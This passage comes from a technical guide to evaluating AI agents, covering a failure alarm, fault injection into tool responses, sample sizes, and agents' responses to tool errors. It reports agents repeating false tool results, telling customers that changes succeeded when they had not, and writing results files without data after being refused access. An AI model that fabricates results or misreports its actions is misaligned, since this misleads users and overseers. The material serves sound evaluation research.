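S₁ to S_t are the judge's scores, p₀ is their probability density in failed runs, and p₁ is their density in successful runs. Nobody knows these densities, so E-valuator estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step number, it fits a simple model that predicts the probability of success, g, from the scores so far. If π is the overall share of past runs that succeeded, then

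M_t = [(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, but the scores in the current run suggest a 20% chance of success. Then M_t = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a run that fails as in one that succeeds.

E-valuator raises an alarm when M_t exceeds a threshold, which it sets using a second set of past runs. It keeps only the successful runs, finds the highest value M_t reached in each, and sets the threshold near the high end of these maximums. Because each maximum covers a whole run, the threshold already accounts for checking M_t repeatedly.

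The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the threshold it sets from past runs will flag at most a share α of future successful runs, however many steps they take. If α and δ are both 5%, it needs at least 59 successful runs to set the threshold (log(0.05) / log(0.95), rounded up). With 200, it uses the fifth-highest peak as the threshold. That would have flagged four of the 200 runs, or 2%, which is below the 5% limit to allow for an unrepresentative sample.

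The guarantee holds even if the judge is bad or the estimate of M_t is poor, though the alarm will then miss most failures. It requires new runs to come from the same distribution as past ones. A new model, harder tasks or a changed judge can therefore invalidate the guarantee, as they can the corrected success rates in the previous section.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. On HotpotQA, with false alarms limited to 40%, the results were:

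| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a threshold set on past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within the limit on false alarms and caught more than twice as many failures as the only other method that stayed within it. But few companies would accept an alarm that interrupts almost a third of successful runs, and it would miss more failures under a stricter limit.

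The savings from stopping early were modest too. On one set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the usual tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have done almost as well. In the best case, E-valuator kept 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the tokens.

An alarm also doesn't identify the faulty step, because M_t combines all the scores so far. The airline needs the alarm to sound before step 5. The study measured how quickly E-valuator stopped failing runs, but its tasks were questions and calculations with no bookings to change, so it didn't measure how often an alarm would come before an irreversible write.

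## How to test an agent with altered tool responses

An evaluator changes only what a tool returns to the agent, keeping the task, instructions, tools, model and settings the same, and compares the results with those of ordinary runs. Engineers call this fault injection when the change makes a tool fail or return something wrong.

Suppose an evaluator runs the invented airline's flight change task 20 times with the real policy and 20 times with a version that forbids changes to economy tickets. The agent changes the flight in 19 of the first 20 runs and 7 of the second 20. The policy clearly affects the agent's decisions, but in those 7 runs it read the prohibition and changed the flight anyway.

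### Which response to alter

The most obvious responses to alter are those that come just before a write, such as the policy or the fare. But a response that looks unimportant can matter too. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document at a time from a search agent's results and let the agent continue from that point. They did this for all 23,322 documents that the agent read while answering 1,000 questions. One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model couldn't answer the question from this document alone, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

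About 36% of the documents were like this one. They didn't help a separate model that read them alone, but on balance the agent did worse without them. An evaluator who alters only the responses that contain the answer would miss these documents. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The study included no replays with nothing deleted, so chance variation may account for part of the 36%.

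The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered tools' definitions rather than their responses, and compared 67 altered runs by one model, Hunyuan-3-High, with unaltered runs of the same tasks. Replacing a tool's description did the most damage, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered success by only about five percentage points.

### What to change it to

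| Change | Example for the flight search | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No results | Whether the agent admits that it doesn't know |
| Obviously wrong | Flight 164 costs an extra $45,000 | Whether the agent notices an absurd value |
| Plausible but wrong | Flight 164 costs an extra $25 | Whether the agent checks before it charges |
| Contradictory | The search gives $25, the fare page $45 | How the agent resolves a conflict |

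In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 418 factual questions with three kinds of false search results. If the question was who the German chancellor is, the false answer might be plausible ("Olaf Scholz", a former chancellor), invented ("Teslan Fengrave") or unrelated ("11", the answer to a different question). Agents that received the false answer gave it as their own 68.0% of the time when it was plausible, 36.9% when it was invented and 12.6% when it was unrelated. A test that uses only absurd errors would make agents look much more careful than they are.

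Plausible errors are harder to interpret, because an agent that cannot check a fare does nothing wrong by believing it. Yang and colleagues therefore also asked the models the same questions without tools. On questions that a model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts, a plausible false tool result still replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. In a smaller test with 90 questions, the figure was between 33% and 40% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6.

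Even this isn't always a mistake, because a search should override a model's memory when the fact may have changed. However, the 14 models did little better on facts that never change. All of them knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading altered search results.

The false content should also arrive through the tool. Six models adopted wrong calculations 40.2% of the time when a code tool returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the same output appeared in the user's message. Pasting a false result into the prompt is therefore no substitute for altering the tool's response, although the two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all.

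An altered response usually differs from the original in length as well as content. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat a call that has just failed, controlled for length by comparing the error message with a neutral response padded to the same length. The main effect barely changed, so the extra length didn't explain it.

### Once or persistently

An evaluator can alter a single response from a tool to test whether the agent recovers when the tool works again. Altering every response instead tests whether the agent detects that the tool is unreliable and does something else, such as asking a person.

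If an agent repeats a call during a persistent fault, it should normally get the same false response. Otherwise it can detect the fault by calling twice, which might not work with a real fault. Yang and colleagues stored each altered search result and returned it whenever any model made the same search, so the models also faced the same errors.

### Fresh runs and replays

In a fresh run, the agent starts from the beginning and the test software alters the response when the agent makes the chosen call. This is easy to set up, but in some runs the agent never makes that call. In the 90-question test, Claude Sonnet 5 received the false response in 60% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in all of them. The evaluator should report the share of runs that received the false response and calculate adoption only among those runs. Comparisons between agents still need care because each agent may have received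 the false response on different questions.

A replay starts from a recorded run. The evaluator restores the environment to its state just before a chosen tool response, gives the agent the record up to that point, alters the response and lets the agent continue. All runs continued from that point then have the same history. This works only if the evaluator can restore the environment, which rules out most live websites. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated retailer for this reason. Its software repeats every recorded action and checks that each response matches the original exactly before it changes anything.

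Any replay test needs a control in which nothing is changed. Canale and Soulis tested whether a model could rescue a failed run by replacing one of the agent's actions. They selected 62 failed runs on tasks that the agent usually failed. When they restarted the agent at a random step and changed nothing, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. An evaluator who compared altered replays only with the original failures would credit the alteration with recoveries that happen without it.

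The control has to start from the same step as the altered replay. In one refund task, the agent succeeded in none of five unchanged replays from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43.

### How many repeats

Identical runs can end differently, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran the same coding model twice on 980 web development tasks at this setting, and 113 of the results (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. If an evaluator ran each task once with the original tool responses and once with altered ones, a change in 11.5% of the results would be no evidence that the alteration had an effect.

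The variation doesn't fully average out over a large test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten passes through the test for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature. The highest and lowest scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, one difference in wording led the agent to search one file instead of a whole folder, and only the broader search led to a correct repair. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, detecting a five-point difference takes two passes per agent, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36.

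Tests with altered responses are usually smaller, but the effects can be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs in each condition. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% takes about 79 runs with the original response and 79 with the altered one. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 of each.

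Ten repeats of eight tasks don't count as 80 independent runs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating them this way makes significance tests unreliable. If an agent always did the same thing on a given task, ten repeats would be worth no more than one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) therefore separates the variance between tasks, B, from the variance between runs of the same task, W. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average is

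B / n + W / (n × T)

Suppose B is 0.10 and W is 0.06. With 100 runs, the standard error is 4 percentage points if each run uses a different task, and 10 points if 10 tasks are run ten times each. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces the error in the comparison further, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

Running more tasks is therefore better for estimating an average effect, but learning how an agent behaves on one task requires repeated runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten runs for each combination and found that its consistency measure had a reliability of only 0.66, where 1 would be perfect. The paper recommends at least 30 runs.

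### True, misleading and withheld evidence

Comparing true tool responses with false ones measures how much damage the false ones do but doesn't show whether the agent would have done better without the tool's evidence. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) added a third condition that withholds the evidence. The agent can still search and has the same instructions and eight-step limit, but its searches return nothing useful, so it has to rely on what it already knows.

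In the misleading condition, the agent gets paragraphs from pages other than the one it needs. The study used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several pages, and FEVER, where the agent judges whether evidence supports a claim. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the right answer (F1, from 0 to 100), and FEVER scores are the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Test and model | True | Misleading | Withheld |
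|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 0.3 | 11.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 4.7 | 22.3 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 2.8 | 52.7 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 11.0 | 67.1 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 3.1 | 42.5 |

In every case, misleading evidence was worse than no evidence. The same was true when Qwen2.5-7B used a calculator for school mathematics problems. It got 83% right with true results, 52% with no results and 14% with false results.

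Zhang and colleagues checked several other explanations with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. A better search tool raised the score with true evidence to 54.9 but left the other two scores almost unchanged, so a weak search tool didn't explain the results. Wrong pages on related subjects lowered the score to 9.5, nearly as harmful as the original misleading paragraphs. When only the first search led to a wrong page, the score recovered to 39.1, well above the 22.3 with no evidence. In another test, however, corrupting only the first result caused much of the total damage to this model's performance, so recovery may depend on what the bad response contains.

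These low scores don't prove that the agents believed what they read. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when the evidence was misleading, so in many runs it may have kept searching until it ran out of steps. On FEVER, Llama was right only 3.1% of the time, far less often than random guessing among the test's few possible verdicts would be. Reading the trajectories would show how many runs ended with a wrong answer and how many with no answer.

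The models, GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 models, are also from 2024, so current agents may search more effectively or give up on a bad source sooner. The scores are mainly useful for showing what the third condition adds.

### When a tool is worse than no tool

With all three scores, an evaluator can work out how often a tool can mislead an agent before the agent would do better without its evidence. Zhang and colleagues don't report this break-even share, so the figures below are a new calculation from their scores. If a share m of runs gets misleading evidence throughout and the rest get true evidence, the average score with the tool equals the score without evidence when

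m × misleading + (1 − m) × true = withheld

and so

m = (true − withheld) / (true − misleading)

For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, this is (44.8 − 22.3) / (44.8 − 4.7) = 22.5 / 40.1, or about 56%. For GPT-4o, it is (65.8 − 52.7) / (65.8 − 2.8) = 13.1 / 63.0, or about 21%.

The stronger model has the lower limit because it scores much higher without the tool. True evidence raises GPT-4o's score by only 13.1 points, while misleading evidence lowers it by 49.9. If 30% of runs were misleading, the tool would raise Qwen2.5-7B's average from 22.3 to 32.8 but lower GPT-4o's from 52.7 to 46.9. A company that upgrades its model should therefore check whether an unreliable tool is still worth using.

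The figure for GPT-4o is rough because it comes from only 100 questions. If chance shifted the 13.1-point gap by up to five points either way, the break-even share could be anywhere from 13% to 29%. The calculation also assumes that runs with misleading results are no more common on hard questions than on easy ones, and that the tool returns misleading results throughout a run or not at all. When only the first search goes wrong, as in the test where Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, the tool is worth having even if this happens in every run.

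An agent's score without evidence also limits how much a filter can help. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that repeats each search and blocks the result if the two responses differ too much. When 70% of responses were misleading, it blocked every misleading one, but Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by only 5.9 points and Llama's fell by 4.8. When a response is blocked, the agent must rely on its own knowledge, and Llama scored only 2.9 that way.

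### Faults that the agent could have discovered

A lower score shows that a fault did damage, but not whether the agent should have known better. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, address this by recording what the agent could see when it relied on the fault. They use three definitions:

- **Adoption:** the agent treats the false statement as fact in at least one later message or action. Using the statement only to check it doesn't count.
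- **Counterevidence:** information visible to the agent that is sufficient to refute the false statement. It must come from a source at least as authoritative, concern the same booking or item and the same request, and be unaffected by the fault.
- **First use:** the first later message or action that depends on the fact in question, whether the agent gets it right or wrong.

The definition of counterevidence is strict. For example, if a fault changes the colour of an item in a customer's order, a list of available colours counts as counterevidence only once the agent can tell which entry is the customer's item.

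Every fault must also be discoverable. Before including one, He and colleagues found a sequence of ordinary tool calls, within the agent's permissions, that would reveal the counterevidence before first use. They accepted 120 faults in τ-bench's airline and shop, 30 of each of four kinds, and tested a model on a fault only if it had first completed the same task without one. The five models, all much newer than those in the previous experiment, made 1,191 runs. The table counts only the first run for each model and fault, and leaves out runs where adoption was unclear or the change made no difference to the task:

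| Fault | What refutes it | Runs that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | The outbound date, in the same response | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type changed | The payment identifier, in the same response | 89 of 150 |
| Option changed on an ordered item | The product record, once matched to the item | 47 of 58 |
| Booking update suppressed | Looking up the booking again | 101 of 141 |

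The return date is the clearest case of agents overlooking evidence. The altered booking put the return flight before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same response, yet every agent accepted the booking in every run.

### The suppressed update

In the fourth test, the agent tries to change a flight booking and the tool reports success, but the booking stays the same. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it has adopted the fault. It could have found the problem by looking up the booking first.

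The models differed greatly in whether they did so. These counts, which follow from the published percentages, show when counterevidence appeared in each model's runs:

| Model | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
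| All | 57 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the fault in 101 of the 141 runs. Counterevidence appeared before first use in only 17 of those 101 runs, after first use in 27, and never in 57. Across all 141 runs, 57 had counterevidence before first use. Agents adopted the fault in 17 of these (30%) and in all 84 of the others.

DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked up the booking after a write, and always told the customer something false. A developer could try to fix this by making the scaffold do the lookup after every write. That would help DeepSeek Flash less, since it usually looked but accounted for at least 13 of the 17 runs that adopted the fault anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna always looked, and adopted the fault only once. The DeepSeek models ran with reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use.

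An agent that looks up the booking may also be more careful in other ways, so the gap between 30% and 100% isn't purely the effect of looking. A further experiment gives better evidence. He and colleagues removed a cue that led agents to read the booking again, and compared 115 matched pairs of runs by four of the models:

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the booking again | 61 | 18 |
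| Counterevidence appeared before first use | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the fault | 76 | 115 |

Adoption rose from 66% to 100% even though the models and faults were the same. An adoption rate therefore depends on the interface as well as the agent, and may not hold for the same model in another company's software.

In another experiment, He and colleagues altered the booking record to agree with the false success message, so that looking up the record no longer revealed that the message was false. Adoption rose from 47 of the 56 runs to all 56. The true record had therefore prevented adoption in only nine runs, partly because one of the two models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, never looked up the record.

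An agent's statements at the end of a run are a poor measure of whether it overlooked evidence. In 26 of the 27 runs where counterevidence came too late, the agent eventually stopped repeating the false claim. In 14 of the 17 runs where it had counterevidence from the start and adopted the false claim anyway, it was still repeating the claim at the end. Even a quick correction may not undo the harm if the customer has already acted on the false message.

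### Which conclusion each design supports

The suppressed-update test supports several different conclusions, each based on a different set of runs:

| Conclusion | What the evaluator needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fault spread | A later message or action that relies on the false response | 101 of 141 runs |
| The agent ignored evidence | Counterevidence in the record before first use | 17 of the 57 runs that had it |
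| The agent never looked, or looked too late | A known way to discover the fault, and no counterevidence before first use | 84 of 141 runs |

Reporting only the 101 would suggest that agents widely ignore contrary evidence, when most of them hadn't seen any. The test can't show whether DeepSeek V4 Pro would ignore contrary evidence, because it never saw any. To find out, an evaluator could put the unchanged booking in the same response as the success message.

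None of these results shows whether the agent would do better without the tool. Testing that requires the withheld-evidence condition, which makes little sense for a tool that changes bookings, because the agent can't do the job without it.

### Can automated analysis label these runs?

He and colleagues compared several automated methods with people's labels on 120 runs with faults. The methods had to decide whether the agent adopted the fault and find the step where it first relied on it. The last column counts false alarms among runs where the agent met the fault but didn't adopt it, leaving out runs on which the method gave no verdict:

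| Method | Adoption: F1 | Exact step found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the trajectory, tools and policy | 0.64 | 34% | 15 of 22 |
| Same judge, also told what the fault was and what refutes it | 0.82 | 49% | 16 of 20 |
| AgentRx, adapted to use the same information | 0.82 | 51% | 16 of 30 |
| Rules learned from normal database states | 0.77 | 0% | 29 of 32 |

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look. The agent adopted the fault in 88 of the 120 runs, so a method that labelled every run "adopted" would score 0.85. The false alarms show that these methods often detected a fault in a run, then wrongly reported that the agent had relied on it. The database rules raised no alarms on 40 runs without faults, but flagged nearly every run with a fault, whether or not the agent relied on it.

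AgentRx also did much worse when nothing in the record contradicted the fault. It found 93% of adoptions when counterevidence came before first use and 90% when it came later, but only 9% when it never appeared. An evaluator who relied on AgentRx would miss most of the cases where the agent never looked, which were the largest group in the suppressed-update test.

Someone who injects a fault has an advantage over a general-purpose judge, because they know which fact is false, when the agent received it and which later response would refute it. SSCBench's labelling procedure uses this knowledge to trace the false fact through the record. Its labels matched people's on whether the agent adopted the false fact in 111 of the 120 runs, and on when counterevidence appeared in 66 of the 70 runs where this applied.

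## What agents do when tools fail

The right response to a failed tool call depends on which tool failed, how it failed and whether the fault will pass. An airline's agent can just repeat a flight search that times out, but repeating a payment that times out may charge the customer twice.

### The fault ratio

Rabanser and colleagues summarise an agent's tolerance of faults in one number:

fault ratio = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults

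They cap it at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% with faults has a ratio of 0.75.

A weak agent can have a high ratio. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, added tool failures to existing tests, including the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench:

| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults | Fault ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.1% | 19.3% | 0.91 |
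| GLM-4.7 | 89.5% | 68.4% | 0.76 |

Qwen has the better ratio, but with faults it completed 22 tasks and GLM completed 78. Qwen completed few tasks even without faults. On the shop tasks, where its success rate without faults was higher, faults reduced that rate from 56.1% to 15.8%, a ratio of 0.28.

Because the cap removes chance increases but not chance decreases, an agent that faults don't affect will average slightly below 1. For example, Qwen3-8B completed 16 of 50 airline tasks without faults and 19 with them, presumably by chance, and the cap lowers its ratio from 1.19 to 1.

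Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Most had fault ratios close to 1. This is less reassuring than it sounds. The test software injects a fault into 20% of calls, mostly timeouts, server errors and rate limits, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries the call itself. Its three attempts succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the share of calls in which the agent sees a fault is

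0.20 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

When about 2% of calls have a fault, an agent that makes ten calls has an 81% chance of meeting none. The near-perfect ratios may therefore reflect the retries more than the agents. Rewording the tasks in casual language, with typos and abbreviations, lowered some models' scores much more, but this change affected every task.

The study also measures outcome consistency. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the evaluator averages the scores over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all or none succeed, 0.36 if four or one succeed, and 0.04 if three or two succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so this measure, like the fault ratio, should be read alongside the success rate. Consistency was low for all 15 models. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order,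 and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

### Explicit errors and timeouts

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, divide error messages by the response they call for:

- If the fault is temporary, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call, provided that repeating it is safe.
- If the message names a faulty argument, the agent should correct it and call again.
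- If the fault is permanent, such as a refusal of access, the agent should stop and tell the user.

Many error messages don't make clear which kind they are. When a file is missing, the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report the problem to the user.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), an early test of these responses, used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models. With faults in about 17.5% of calls, agents completed 79 of 80 runs when all the faults were timeouts and 75 of 80 when they were all rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most harmful fault, but a difference of four runs could easily be chance. Gupta also reports that some agents abandoned the task instead of trying again. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one with an extra step for reflecting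 on its failures recovered from 35 of 52, a difference that could also be chance.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based a more realistic mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects. The projects all use MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A language model classified the failures, and the researchers' test software injected faults in the same proportions. Of the injected faults, 91% were permanent and 71% were explicit errors. The mix probably contains too many permanent faults, because people seldom report a timeout that clears up by itself.

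The researchers ran 25 tasks with two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three scaffolds. A model judge scored the results from 0 to 10. Faults lowered the average score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23.

Much of this fall was unavoidable. Once the software chose a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call to any tool, so in roughly two-thirds of runs the tools never worked. The best an agent could do was report the problem, and the judge gave little credit for that. One agent scored 0 on every measure after explaining that it couldn't search the map and offering to try another way. The 60% fall therefore shows how much the tasks depend on tools, but not how well the agents handled losing them.

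After a failed call, agents called a different tool 57% of the time, repeated the same tool 21% of the time and gave up on tools 22% of the time. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model never worked out whether a fault was permanent. It usually suspected that the arguments it had passed to the tool were wrong and tried small variations. After all three of its tools had refused it, one agent reasoned, "Since previous attempts denied access, maybe still can try?" The longest series of repeated calls was 12.

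In Bench2Robust, retrying is usually the right response to a failed call. The software injects a fault into up to 40% of calls, but never more than five in a run or two in a row on the same tool. A third attempt therefore works unless the software has blocked that tool, and then the agent can finish with an equivalent one. Seven models attempted ten sets of tasks, and the injected faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

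The agents did better when the software gave them more information about the tools. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B notes that listed substitute tools, rules for when to retry or stop, and estimates of how often runs recovered from each error. On 402 shop tasks with faults, the success rate rose from 20.1% to 36.9% with no further training. But the software updated the estimates after each run using the benchmark's result for that run, which a deployed agent would seldom have. The researchers also trained models on faulty tools, as a later section describes.

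### The same error, delivered differently

A scaffold can present an error by leaving the message in the tool response, adding advice, or deleting the failed call and describing it elsewhere. Woo and colleagues tested whether this choice changes what the model does next. They fixed the errors and the correct responses in advance, then compared presentations on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They also removed randomness from the models' output, so any difference in a model's behavior came from how the error was presented.

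For permanent errors, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped and told the user this often:

| Delivery | What the model reads | Correct stops |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The failed call, then the error in the tool response | 95% |
| Replacement | No failed call or response. A note describing the failure, attached to an earlier user message where possible | 2% |
| Addition | The failed call and response, then the same note in a new user message | 100% |

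The note said that retrying would not help and that the model should tell the user what had happened. With the replacement delivery, the model almost always ignored this advice.

A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, failed in the same way. Even with a more strongly worded note against calling any tool again, it stopped in 0 of 60 cases. Adding a new user message after the failed exchange raised this to 59 of 60. The position of the text mattered more than its wording, though the experiment doesn't explain why.

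For most other models, the replacement and the addition worked about equally well, and both usually improved on the original delivery. Excluding the two Llama models, the average difference between the replacement and the addition was at most 0.2 percentage points. After a temporary error in an ordinary tool response, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. When a note described the failure instead, the same five almost always made the right call.

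Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. Adding a note raised the share of correct next actions from about 21% to 56% for one model and from 23% to 58% for another. The note contained advice that the original lacked, so this gain combines the effects of advice and position.

The benefit over whole tasks was smaller. The researchers built the addition into software that recognises errors by their wording. On ToolMaze, a test of recovery from tool faults, the software raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another test, Loud/Quiet. One reason may be that the software often failed to recognise the error, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A program given the exact fault the test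 had injected scored 17 to 19 points higher still, although it put its advice in the tool response.

Two teams that test the same model with the same faults can get very different results if their scaffolds handle errors differently. In the MCP study, the planning scaffold tried another tool after 68% of failed calls, while the other two scaffolds did so after 33%. An evaluator comparing models should therefore deliver errors to each model in the same way.

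### Incomplete and inconsistent responses

If a search returns 10 of 25 flights, a good agent requests the rest or says that its list is partial. If a response contradicts something the agent has already read, the agent checks another source before acting.

In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent does immediately after receiving an inconsistent or incomplete tool response. In 53 shop tasks from τ²-bench, they replayed the correct calls as far as an order look-up, then altered the response. They used Qwen3-8B's output probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to call each of 16 tools or reply to the customer next.

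They also measured how predictable the altered text was, first from the tool's definition alone and then from the whole conversation. The table counts the cases where the alteration made each fit worse. An alteration with no real effect would do so about half the time. The last column leaves out cases where the model was already almost certain what to do:

| Altered response | Fits the tool worse | Fits the conversation worse | Changes the likeliest action |
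|---|---|---|---|
| Error message instead of the record | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| False payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |

The error message is easy to detect. The false payment identifier usually stood out only if the right one had appeared earlier in the conversation, which explains all 30 cases in the table. The false status was almost undetectable by either measure, because recognising it requires understanding the shop's policy or what the customer said. It was also the only false value that changed the model's most likely action, sometimes shifting it from reading data towards writing it. An alarm based on surprising text would therefore miss the false status, the more dangerous of the two false values.

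The study didn't let the agent continue, so it measured what the model was inclined to do next, not how the run turned out. Its "incomplete" condition also removed the whole record, which is easier to notice than a list that ends too soon. ReliabilityBench did test partial responses, and agents completed 78 of 80 runs, but its tasks were easy for them even with faults.

Agents in the MCP study often kept working with damaged text when they should have questioned the tool. One fault replaced about a third of the words in each response with random values but marked the call as successful. Runs with this fault contained 7.5 faulty responses on average, compared with 4.2 in runs where every call returned an error.

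### Changed formats

After an update, a tool may rename or rearrange its fields or write dates differently. A sound agent goes by what the values mean and checks any that have become ambiguous. For example, if a tool that wrote 4 May as "2026-05-04" now returns "05/04/2026", the agent should make sure the new value doesn't mean 5 April.

Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and arguments, switched times from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock and wrapped responses in an extra layer. Most models succeeded about as often as before. But the test software updated the tool definitions to match the new names and translated the agent's calls back before running them. An agent has a harder problem when a company changes its booking system but leaves the old definition in the agent's instructions. Its calls may then fail or put a value in the wrong field. Gupta saw such errors spread through later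 calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover such changes.

### False reports of success

When a tool reports that a write succeeded, a careful agent rereads the record before telling the customer, at least when a mistake would be serious. In most runs of SSCBench's suppressed-update test, agents never reread the record or did so too late.

Agents can also fabricate results after an accurate error message. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required downloading data and writing a results file, and made the data service refuse access. Qwen3-8B still wrote a results file without any data in two of six runs, and Qwen3-32B did so in three of six. When the software added its note after the error, both models reported the problem in every run and wrote no files. A test that checked only whether the file existed would have counted the fabricated files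 as successes.

In the MCP study, one agent converted units from memory without calling the conversion tool. The judge gave it 9.3 out of 10 for completing the task and 1.2 for tool use. Agents answered this way in 27 of 450 runs with faults and 21 of 450 without, so faults weren't the main cause.

### Writes whose result is unknown

Suppose the airline's agent charges a customer $45 for a flight change. The payment service takes the money, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. The agent would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived:

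| What the agent does next | If the payment went through | If it never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a new payment | The customer pays $90 | The customer pays $45 |
| Assumes failure and stops | The customer pays $45 for a change that never happens | Nobody loses money |
| Assumes success and changes the flight | Correct, by luck | The airline gives the change away |
| Repeats the request with the same key | The customer pays $45 | The customer pays $45 |
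| Looks up the first request by its key | The agent finds the payment and changes the flight | The agent can safely send the request again |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the agent's software attaches to a request. If the payment service stores and checks these keys, it detects the repeat and doesn't charge again. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The protection can still fail if the software calculates the key from the content of the request and the model words its second request differently.

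Even when a request is safe to repeat, the second reply may get lost too. The customer has then paid at most once, but the agent doesn't know whether to change the flight. The agent may also crash after the first request and restart with no memory of it. Xu (2026) tested these situations in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, using a small system with three kinds of write: adding an alert, updating a support ticket and moving a case to its next stage.

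The full version of the software does three things. It records each action in a ledger before sending it, attaches a key, and after a failure checks the target system to find out what happened. Xu compared it with three simpler versions and with versions that lacked one part. In 100 trials on Linux, the reply to a successful write arrived late or never:

| Software | Write repeated | Result still unknown |
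|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 66 | 100 |
| Ledger and keys, but no check afterwards | 0 | 100 |
| Ledger, keys and check | 0 | 0 |

The second version never repeated a write, but it never determined whether one had succeeded. In separate crash tests, removing the ledger left all 170 completed writes with no record of completion, and recovery fell from 300 of 300 cases to 200.

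The simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update, but none of the case moves. A case could move only if it was still at the expected stage, so the system rejected the second request. An airline could protect a flight change the same way, by accepting a move to flight 164 only if the booking is still on flight 118. A payment has no such natural condition, because a customer may legitimately pay $45 twice.

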